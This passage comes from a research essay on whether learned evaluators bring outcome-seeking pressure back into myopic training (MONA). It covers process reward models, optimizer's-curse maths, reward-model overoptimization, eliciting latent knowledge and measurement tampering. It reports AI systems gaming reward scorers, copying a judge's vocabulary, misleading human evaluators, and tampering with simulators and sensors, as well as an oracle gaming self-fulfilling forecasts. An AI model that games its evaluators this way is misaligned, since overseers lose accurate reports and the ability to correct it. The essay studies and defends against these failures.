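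These later scores influence the planner in January even under the unchanged definition. Training adjusts the January step using only that step's score and carries nothing back from the following June, so the procedure meets the definition of myopic. It is also ordinary actor-critic reinforcement learning, and the January score includes credit for June because the critic learned from the results of earlier Junes.

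A critic can also learn from roll-outs. Starting from some state, the policy finishes the task N times, and the average result becomes the critic's target:

V(s) ≈ (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

A model fitted to many such averages can then forecast results from states it has never seen, without anyone finishing the task.

Having a critic does not by itself undo MONA. In their language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained a critic alongside the policy, but they first split each attempt into separate one-step episodes, so the critic learned only from the current step's score. The pressure returns when a critic learns from the results of later steps.

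### Step scores that forecast the answer

Process reward models, which learn to score reasoning steps, resemble the process supervision that Ought recommended. Whether they qualify as process supervision depends on where their training labels come from.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used human labellers, who read a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A scorer trained on these labels then picked the best of many sampled solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and 78.2% of its picks were correct.

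Lightman and colleagues' labellers judged whether a step was correct and reasonable, not how often it led to success. Outcomes still had some influence, because the labelling screen displayed the answer to the problem and the team preferred to send labellers solutions that its current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The team used the scorer only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not train the solver against it.

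Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with roll-outs. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A second model, the completer, finishes the solution from that step eight times. If five of the eight completions reach the right answer, the step gets a soft score of 5/8, or 0.625. For convenience, the team trained its scorer on a hard version, which is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does. Some invented steps show how these scores can differ from a person's judgement:

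| Step | Right answers in 8 completions | Soft score | Hard score | Careful human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, fairly easy to finish | 5 | 0.625 | 1 | Positive |
| Contains a slip that the completer often repairs | 3 | 0.375 | 1 | Negative |
| Valid, but too hard for the completer to finish | 0 | 0 | 0 | Positive |

The second row describes a known problem. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes completers that correct an error and reach the right answer, so the flawed step receives a good label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that the labels are highly sensitive to which model does the completing. Both papers treat this as noise, which is right if the goal is to know whether a step is correct. But a value function describes what follows under a particular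 policy, so its labels should change with the completer. In planning, this dependence on the completer is the cause for concern, because moving the register in January gets a high label if the completer will narrow the definition in June.

Training Mistral-7B, a small model, with Math-Shepherd's scorer as a fixed source of reward raised its accuracy on grade-school word problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training it with a scorer that judged only whole solutions raised accuracy to 81.8%.

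Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, came closer to an actor-critic method. They scored a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, so five successes in eight completions would average (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25. To save on roll-outs, they built a search tree of partial solutions, using the actual result where a branch reached a final answer and the value model's prediction elsewhere. They then trained the value model on the averages in the tree and the policy on solutions that ended correctly. The two models shared most of their parameters. Chen and colleagues started from about 15,000 questions with answers but no worked solutions and ran the cycle three times, so the later trees used predictions from a value model trained on earlier results.

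Later work distinguishes more explicitly between judging a step and forecasting where it leads. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains separate signals for the two, and says a value model trained only on final outcomes "implicitly learns to foresee the future". A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), says such step scores are effectively Q-values. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when an AI acts in an environment, unlike in mathematics, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. Step scores are therefore most likely to be outcome forecasts when they are used for planners.

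Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd and AlphaMath among the methods that their ban on observed consequences rules out. Math-Shepherd uses a frozen model to finish the task, the same arrangement that let nationality back into the loan decisions. This does little harm in mathematics, where a planner cannot easily change the answer key. Even there, a matching answer shows only that the attempt succeeded. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding the final answer leads models to guess an answer and check it, because the reward cannot distinguish this from deriving it. A step that sets up a good guess would also do well in roll-outs.

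### Training against a scorer that never changes

Designers could train an evaluator once and then freeze it. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Under Attack* with two published step scorers. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition, with the scorer's output as the only reward. One scorer, from the Skywork family, estimates the probability of success after each step, so it is a value model. The other, from the Qwen family, looks for the first wrong step.

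Both scorers failed when a model was trained to raise their scores. With the Skywork scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of right answers peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen scorer, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to reply with a single, error-free sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

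The team then took the Skywork-trained model's solutions to the following year's problems and reworded them without changing the mathematics. Solutions from the untrained model averaged 0.246, those from the trained model 0.641, and the reworded ones 0.472. Style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest survived rewording, but it probably did not reflect much better mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems was so low.

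These results are severe partly because the task was so hard. A model this small could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so it had little chance to raise its score by solving them. A stronger planner might have earned more reward from real solutions. But one scorer forecast success and the other checked steps, and training against either led the planner to write something like plan C, the safety campaign whose paperwork resembles past successes. The scorers were frozen, so they were not corrected when the planner gave wrong answers.

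*ScalePRM* (2025) reports related tricks. Models trained on learned scores appended unrelated problems they had already solved, and the reward model gave them perfect marks for the wrong task. When the reward included the share of correct steps, models split simple operations into many small steps. Under a different formula, they put the whole solution into one step, since one correct step out of one is a perfect share. With rules on format and penalties for the number of steps, training on learned scores beat training on true answers in competition mathematics. Designers can detect and patch such tricks when they have an answer key, but a city that relies on forecasts because results take years has no equivalent.

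### Refitting repairs one error and opens another

The city could refit its predictor on the results of the plans it carries out. Suppose the original training records include no change in reporting rules, so the predictor forecasts 0 for plan B, the new reporting rule. It still overrates plan C and is right about plan A, the rebuilt junctions.

| State of the predictor | A: rebuild junctions | B: change the reporting rule | C: resemble past successes | Highest forecast |
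|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 20 | 0 | 60 | C |
| Refitted after the city tries C | 20 | 0 | 5 | A |
| Refitted again after one trial of B | 20 | 45 | 5 | B |

The frozen predictor ranks C first every year. One refit corrects that, and the city gets the plan it wants until a single trial of B moves B ahead of A. This would happen even if the forecast for B moved only halfway to the trial result, to 22.5. It can also happen without anyone intending to rig the count. If the national government changes the definition of an injury for unrelated reasons, the resulting drop in the count still enters the city's records.

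The earlier argument, that each new round of training extends a trick one step further back, assumed that the evaluator could predict exactly what the latest planner would achieve from a moved register. A learned predictor has to learn this, either from a case in which someone moved the register and then narrowed the definition, or by generalising from something similar. While the forecast for B is 0, the city has no reason to choose B, so the forecast could stay wrong for a long time. The pressure returns only after the records contain a rigged result, but then it returns for every later plan.

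A frozen predictor can also favour B from the start. If the city redefined injuries ten years ago and the count fell, the predictor may have learned before it was frozen that redefining injuries lowers the count. If it is built on a large language model, its training data probably also included accounts of organisations that improved their statistics by changing what they counted. Freezing therefore keeps out only tricks that the predictor had not already seen or inferred.

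MONA's Theorem 3.1 still holds within each round, because the planner gains nothing in January from the count in June. But the theorem's causal diagram doesn't include refitting the evaluator. June's count changes the evaluator that scores plans the following January, and moving the register can then earn the highest approval on its own.

How often the designers refit determines how quickly this can happen and whether anyone can notice. AlphaMath refits between rounds, and a city that did so could compare the new forecasts with the old ones before training resumed and ask why a moved register had gone from 0 to 45. In an actor-critic method, the evaluator changes throughout training, so there is no natural point for this check. Both practices occur with language models. The 2026 survey describes some roll-out scores that researchers compute in advance for a fixed dataset and others that they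 assign during training, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists process scores for search agents that change along with the policy. Refitting doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. Lightman and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small scorer used to choose which solutions to label, met an instability they could not diagnose, and ended up with reward models no better than before.

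The city could refit the predictor only on results that the overseer has accepted as honest, or label the rigged results so that the predictor learns to score them lower. Either method requires someone to recognise rigging after it happens, which MONA was designed to make unnecessary.

### What Heath's pilot tested

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath trained the two classifiers behind his approval signal on labels of this kind, for moves sampled from the camera game.

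| Training signal | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About a million |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | About a million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The absence of hacking is encouraging but weak evidence. The first two rows come from data that MONA's designers had released, and only the last is Heath's own training run. That run used a different network, processed rewards differently, and had about 650 times less training. The gap between 11.9% and 99.9% therefore cannot show how much worse learned approval performs than exact approval. Measuring that would require running exact approval with the same set-up for the same 1,536 steps.

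The agent also had little opportunity to hack. Its average true return was −0.363, compared with −0.50 for an agent that stood still for all 50 moves of a game. Heath acknowledges that his approver may have been too weak to train any coherent behaviour. He did not see strong hacking in any run with learned approval, but these runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, most used a single random seed, and his classifiers were simple logistic models. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Heath discloses that language-model agents wrote some of the code and ran some of the experiments, and he has published the configurations and outputs so that others can check them.

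The main limitation, which a longer run would not remove, is that the approver learned from labels that marked which behaviour counted as hacking. A city could build a similar evaluator only if it already knew which past drops in its injury count were rigged. The pilot tests whether a learned model can stand in for an overseer who recognises hacking, but not what happens when the model has learned only from scores.

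### A predictor that has seen only scores

The same game could test this if the experimenter replaced Heath's two classifiers with one model that predicts the points the agent will receive from a given state and move until the end of the game. The game awards points for both boxes when the agent has blocked the camera, and nothing in the training data would mark those points as illegitimate. Training would remain fully myopic and use the model's forecast as the approval.

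The experiment would vary which records the model starts with and how often it learns from new ones. The starting records could come entirely from agents that push one box into the hole, or could include a small share of games, perhaps one in a hundred, in which an agent blocked the camera and collected the reward twice. The experimenter could freeze the model, refit it ten times during training, or refit it after every batch of games. Each combination would need about a million steps and ten seeds, as in MONA's original neural-network experiment. Ordinary reinforcement learning and exact approval would run on the same code, and the experimenter should discount any run in which the agent neither hacked nor learned the task.

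If the argument about plan B is right, a frozen model with honest records should produce the intended behaviour, at least until the agent finds something the model mispredicts. If the frozen model's records include the trick, the agent should learn it from the start. The refitted models should begin like the frozen model with honest records and change after some agent blocks the camera by chance and collects twice, with the continuously refitted model probably changing first. If hacking did not appear even when the records included the trick and the agents played well, that would be strong evidence against the view that learned forecasts bring back outcome grading, at least in a game this simple.

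Heath's proposals include training for as long as the original experiments did, and approving moves by simulating the rest of the game with either the overseer or the agent in control. Those runs would cover the fourth and fifth of MONA's six ways to construct approval. They would not show whether a predictor that starts out honest stays honest as it learns. To test that, the experimenter should also track the predictor's forecast for a blocked camera throughout training. If the forecast rises well before agents start blocking the camera regularly, the rise could serve as a warning for anyone who refits a predictor between rounds.

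## How far a planner can exploit a predictor's errors

Every learned predictor makes errors, and choosing the plan with the highest forecast tends to select one whose forecast is too high. This happens even if the predictor is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero for each plan. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

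### The optimizer's curse

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that an unbiased predictor does not, on average, underestimate the plan it ranks highest. That plan's forecast is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true value is no higher. Its error (forecast minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best plan's. The best plan's error is zero on average because the predictor is unbiased, so the top-ranked plan's average error is zero or more.

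If a planner chooses among three equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The average error rises to 1.54 standard deviations with ten options and about 3.24 with 1,000. If a city has 1,000 equally good plans for reducing injuries, and its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 injuries, the plan with the best forecast looks about 32 injuries better than it is.

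Equally good plans are the worst case. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, a pattern that held when Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulated figures. Suppose the plans' true values also have a standard deviation of 10. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, and the top forecast is about 46 above average. The part of this lead that is real is, on average,

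forecast lead × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

or 46 × 100/200 = 23. The other half is error. The city still chose well, because even the truly best of the 1,000 plans would be only about 32 above average.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to average each forecast with what the analyst would have expected before seeing it, giving less weight to less reliable forecasts. If all forecasts are equally reliable, this reduces the 46 to 23 but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the city picks the same plan but is less surprised by the outcome.

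The remedy can change the choice when some forecasts are more reliable than others. Suppose past plans cut injuries by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation of forecast errors is 5 for rebuilt junctions (plan A) and 30 for safety campaigns (plan C). The adjusted forecast is 10 + 0.8 × (20 − 10) = 18 for A and 10 + 0.1 × (60 − 10) = 15 for C, so the city now prefers A. But the city has to know that forecasts for plans like C are unreliable. The predictor may still assign high confidence to its forecast for C, because C resembles successful plans in its training data.

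### A few enormous errors

These calculations assume normal errors, which are almost never enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The table compares normal errors that have a standard deviation of 10 with heavy-tailed errors for which that chance is (10/x)² when x is large.

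| How rare the error is | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| One plan in 1,000 | Above 31 | Above 316 |
| One plan in 100,000 | Above 43 | Above 3,162 |

If true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100,000 plans is only about 44 better than average. If the predictor's errors are heavy-tailed, the plan with the highest forecast therefore almost certainly has one of the largest errors and is otherwise ordinary. Searching more plans raises the highest forecast without improving the choice. Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this for errors that are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than true value does. As the forecast required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected plans falls back to that of a plan chosen without any forecast. If the independent errors have sufficiently light tails and true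 value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising.

Developers often try to limit such errors by penalising a planner for moving away from its original behaviour. They usually measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q(x) is the original chance of producing output x and P(x) is the new one. KL is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the planner favours outputs that it used to produce rarely.

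This penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed. In the example above, one plan in ten billion has an error above a million. A planner that learned to propose such plans one time in a thousand would raise its average score by at least 1,000, with a KL of only about 0.015. By comparison, picking the best of 1,000 drafts has a KL of about 5.9.

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They tested two open reward models on random text and on text from a chatbot, and most of the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with extreme scores. A chatbot that used the best result 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a KL of 13.35, which is a very small gain for so large a KL. This is reassuring about those two models, although Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not independent of quality and that future sources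 of reward may have heavier tails. Bounding the scores prevents the problem, and a city can easily bound its forecasts, since no plan can prevent more injuries than would otherwise occur.

### The true score rises and then falls

Training also changes the plans a planner proposes, so it can move towards plans that were not in the predictor's training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with GPT-3 models that are now several generations old. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

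They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning on the proxy's scores and by best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. With d as the square root of KL, the gold score R, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how quickly optimization improves the answers at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy and on the optimization method. The team fitted the best-of-n curve to data with n up to 1,000, and the curve correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

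For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 drafts. It falls back to its starting value when d is 5, which would take about 200 billion drafts. Choosing among drafts is therefore a fairly weak form of search. Reinforcement learning, which *Reward Under Attack* used against its frozen step scorers, can move much further because each update starts from the result of the last one.

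Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones. Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, because under the formula for the winner's lead, a higher forecast always means a higher true value on average, though the true value rises by less than the forecast.

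Larger proxies had smaller values of β. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When the optimized model had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it gained less because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mild evidence that stronger planners don't necessarily exploit predictors more. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes. They also noted that neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy, and warned that their curves may not hold for models that can.

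Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much search a given amount of data can support. For M comparisons and a KL limit of K, their theory says that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Beyond a KL of about log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, further search has no more information to use and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Experiments testing the dependence on M used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and then used to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, log M explained 99.0%, √M 80.3%, and M itself 57.1%. The first two are too close to tell apart here,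 but both grow very slowly. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The theory assumes that knowing the value of one answer doesn't help predict the value of another, so labels can only help by identifying the best labelled answer. If the true values of past plans have a standard deviation of 10, a city with accurate results for 200 of them can expect to do about 27 better than average. This rises to about 32 with 1,000 past plans and 39 with 10,000. A real predictor can do better by generalising to new plans, as Aouad and colleagues' proxies did, but the measured gains of those proxies grew about as slowly as the theory predicts.

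### Designs, simulated worlds and judges

Engineers meet the same problem when they use a learned model to search for better designs. In offline model-based optimization, they train a model on a fixed database of designs and measured results, then search for a design with a high predicted score without running new experiments. The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the design step by step in whatever direction raises the predicted score. It can easily leave the region covered by the database and end at a design that has a high predicted score but isn't actually good.

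Brandon Trabucco and colleagues proposed conservative objective models in 2021 to prevent this. While training the model, they search for designs that it may be overrating and train it to lower those scores, so that designs outside the database look less attractive. But in *Design-Bench* (2022), a set of such tasks from several fields, simple methods such as ordinary gradient ascent did comparatively well when all methods faced the same conditions. *Design-Bench* concluded that the field needed more careful tuning and standardised comparison. A search can therefore exploit the learned model's errors, but this does not ruin every search.

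The problem can be more severe when an agent learns inside a simulated world. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing, but this did not work in the real game. Adding randomness to the simulation made it harder to exploit. Replacing the world model in *RLHS* with a weaker one had a much milder effect.

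Language models are now often used to judge other models' work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer that made changes to an AI system and kept those that a fixed judge scored higher. The optimizer had no information that the judge was sensitive to certain keywords, but it still found that copying the judge's vocabulary raised the score more easily than doing precise work. On a set of 47 contract-analysis cases, the pass rate was 100% in the exploited evaluation and 68.1% in a clean run.

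Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code quality, using 54 software repositories with reference scores. Four rounds of stricter definitions, score caps and instructions to check the work did not raise accuracy past a ceiling. A sixth version, which made the judge write its reasons before its score, raised exact agreement with the reference scores by 9.3 percentage points to 51.85%. The improvement is modest and the test is small. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that only 15 of the reference scores came directly from people, and warns against fitting one law to experiments that use different tasks and measures. The same caution applies to using Gao's curves for city planning.

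A judge can look accurate overall and still choose badly. For example, if a predictor forecasts more injuries in large cities than in small ones, its forecasts will correlate well with results across cities, but city size doesn't help it choose between two plans for the same city. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found this problem in a test with 5,000 prompts and four answers to each. A judge's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated how useful it was for picking the best answer.

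Replacing the predictor with a person who reads plans in advance does not remove the problem, because people also make errors that a planner can exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards based on human approval, then had people with limited time check the answers. After training, the evaluators accepted wrong answers 24.1 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18.3 points more often on programming problems, though the models had not become better at the tasks. When only correct answers were rewarded, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, this reward did not encourage clear explanations, so evaluators often marked correct answers as "unsure". The real shoppers in *RLHS* were misled in a similar way to the evaluators who accepted wrong answers.

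### How much the defences help

The most direct defence is pessimism, which lowers a plan's score where the forecast is uncertain. Conservative objective models do this, and so does the adjustment that changed the city's choice from plan C to plan A. Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhu and colleagues that a planner trained on a pessimistic estimate can succeed where one trained on the plain estimate fails, provided that the data cover the right cases. Pessimism works only if the predictor's uncertainty is highest where its errors are largest.

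One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several predictors and see where they disagree. Averaging their forecasts also cancels some of the errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed both uses. If J predictors each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

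The next table applies this to 1,000 equally good plans when each predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 10.

| Predictors averaged | Correlation | Standard deviation of averaged error | How much the winner is overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 24 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 23 |

Ten independent predictors cut the overstatement by more than two-thirds. Ten that share half their error variance cut it by only a quarter, and adding 90 more barely helps. Predictors trained on the same city's records will probably share many errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement cannot reveal errors common to all the predictors. If every predictor overrates plan C, they will agree, and the city will see a confident forecast. Only an outside check on true quality can expose the error. In earlier experiments they review, ensembles often reduced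 overoptimization but did not eliminate it. The reductions were especially common when ensemble members differed before reward training began.

The evidence for penalizing plans that stray from known ones is weaker. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score the model reached at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted like stopping training earlier, though they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

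Stopping early is still useful, and the best-of-n curve suggests that it gives up little of the possible gain. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, ten drafts give a gold score of 0.90, a hundred give 1.18, and the peak of 1.25 needs about 1,400. A city that stops at a hundred loses about 6% of the possible gain and stays well away from the decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, which tunes the strength of the search, and reports that such hedging significantly outperformed ordinary best-of-n sampling. But finding the peak in the true score requires measuring some true results as well as forecasting them.

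Fresh labels attack the errors themselves. Developers can stop optimizing partway, collect new judgements of what the model now produces, and retrain the proxy. If they divide the same total distance d into k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve predicts an extra gold score of

βd log k

Three rounds would add 1.10βd and ten 2.30βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and the team expected it to fail for large k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that overoptimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. For the city, each new label is the result of a finished plan. That result may take a year to arrive, and it may lead the predictor to learn that changing the reporting rule works.

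### A wrong forecast and a bad measure

These defences make the forecast more accurate or limit the damage when it is wrong. But the forecast for Plan B is already correct, since the new reporting rule would cut recorded injuries by 45, as predicted. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this kind of failure in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, where they assume that an agent knows exactly how the world works but has a flawed objective. In their example, an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. Because most outages come from protective shutdowns, it loosens the safety thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass.

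Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a highly capable agent needs an impractically detailed objective to avoid catastrophe. Their main theorem makes the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, but they argue that allowing similar outcomes to have similar values would not help much. They show that a crude objective can still be useful if the agent's optimization is limited by the right amount. Limiting the planner's search therefore helps with both forecast errors and a flawed objective, while improving the predictor helps only with forecast errors and can make the harm from a flawed objective worse.

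The register shows within a year that the forecast for plan C was wrong, but it matches the forecast for plan B, so plan B looks like a success. Experiments with gold models measure only failures like plan C's, because they treat the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation, since real labels can also differ from what people want.

### Better predictors against stronger search

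Whether better predictors can keep up with stronger search depends partly on how long each takes to improve. A planner can write another thousand drafts in minutes, but finding out how a plan turned out may take years. Under Aouad and colleagues' theory, the amount of search that the data can support, measured by KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of M, the amount of data. In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence also grows with the logarithm of n, the number of drafts, so ten times as many drafts should need roughly ten to a hundred times as much data. To avoid overoptimization, designers therefore have to increase their data at least as fast as they expand the search, with diminishing gains.

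An experiment on software could check this, because engineers can measure results quickly. A planner would propose changes to make a program run faster, and a predictor would forecast each change's speed-up before anyone ran it. The experimenter would train predictors on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 past changes, have each choose from sets of ten to 100,000 proposed changes, and find the set size at which the measured speed-up peaks. If that size grows with the training data at least as fast as planners' searches are likely to grow, predictors are improving fast enough for the larger searches.

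The experimenter should repeat this with stronger planners while keeping the predictor fixed. Gao and colleagues found that the peak hardly moved when they used a larger model, but current planners have far more information about how learned evaluators fail. One group of planners should therefore receive a description of the predictor's known weaknesses, and another should train directly on its scores. If stronger planners reach the peak earlier, or their measured speed-up falls more steeply after it, collecting more results will not be enough, and the predictor will have to improve along with the planner.

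## Whether the forecast describes the world or only the record, and whether it changes what happens

Even a predictor that made no errors on the city's records could mislead the city, because it forecasts recorded injuries rather than actual ones. Its forecasts also affect which plan the city adopts, so it might score better by influencing that choice than by forecasting each plan accurately.

### The diamond and the camera

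*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about the gap between what a record shows and what is true in the world. In its main example, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and mechanisms that people can't follow the AI's plans. A predictor forecasts what the cameras will show under each plan, and the AI carries out a plan whose forecast looks good. One plan keeps thieves out, while another lets them take the diamond and makes the camera go on showing it. In both cases, the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a safe diamond.

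To forecast the footage correctly under the second plan, the predictor has to know about the tampering and account for it. ARC calls this knowledge latent because it shapes the forecast without appearing in it, and asks how to train the predictor to report it. An overseer who consults a prediction market faces the same difficulty. Plan B, the new reporting rule, is an easier case because anyone who reads it can see what it does.

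One remedy is to train a second model, called a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers would train it on easy cases, where people know the answer, and then use it on hard ones. But on the easy cases, a reporter that translates what the predictor has worked out would do no better than one that answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. The two disagree only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the city needs the reporter.

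Collecting more labels doesn't distinguish the two reporters, since people can label only the cases they understand. Wrong labels favor the imitator, because they penalize only the translator in cases where people were fooled. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a theorem about this situation.

Another remedy is to favour the simplest reporter, in the hope that translating from the predictor is simpler than imitating a person. A commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification* doubted this, because an honest reporter may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor, and a strict preference for simplicity could rule out such a reporter. This objection seems serious, since the translation may get longer as predictors grow, while the person to imitate stays the same.

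ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a way to look for tampering without asking the model questions. In ordinary cases, the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because the diamond stays in the vault. If the predictor reaches the same forecast for a new plan through a different internal process, the overseer treats the plan as suspicious. But a good new plan may also work in an unfamiliar way. And if the ordinary cases already include tampering, as the city's records would if officials had once redefined an injury, tampering counts as normal.

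*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a list containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run commands on the list, and three checks measure shine, hardness and printed description. In one program, the protector rewrites the shine and description checks so that they always indicate a diamond, and the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock. All three checks then come out positive even though the diamond is gone.

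The training set has 5,000 programs simple enough for the checks to be reliable and 20,000 harder ones for which they may not be. In half of the harder programs all three checks are positive, and in a fifth of that half the diamond is missing. The task is to separate real diamonds from fake ones without true labels for the harder programs. Another of the team's four datasets consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes forges its bank's website to deceive an auditor.

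The team's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. So a model that predicts measurements contains some recoverable information about whether they are genuine. But the tampering came from hand-written templates and prompts, and no planner had been trained to get past the detectors.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A published forecast can also change the result it describes. Armstrong and O'Rorke simulated this in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), where an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors and consumers see the prediction, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 100 without any prediction, a prediction of p leads to a profit of

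70 + 0.6p

Publishing a prediction of 100 leads to a profit of 130, which makes the prediction wrong. Only a prediction of 175 comes true, so an oracle scored on its published predictions does best by announcing 175. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that this is the wrong incentive when people ask about future risks, because they want a warning that leads them to prevent the danger.

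Armstrong and O'Rorke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle. The system occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and only the hidden answers count towards its score. The effects of a published answer can't raise that score, so the oracle learns to predict 100, the profit when nobody reads the prediction. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this with the kind of diagram that MONA's designers later used. The actual state of the world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state.

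In the experiment, the error on hidden answers fell to zero, but the error on published answers did not. For the company above, the error on published answers would stay at 30. The method is also slow to gather data. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs a million questions to get 10,000 scored answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the model that the system uses for planning.

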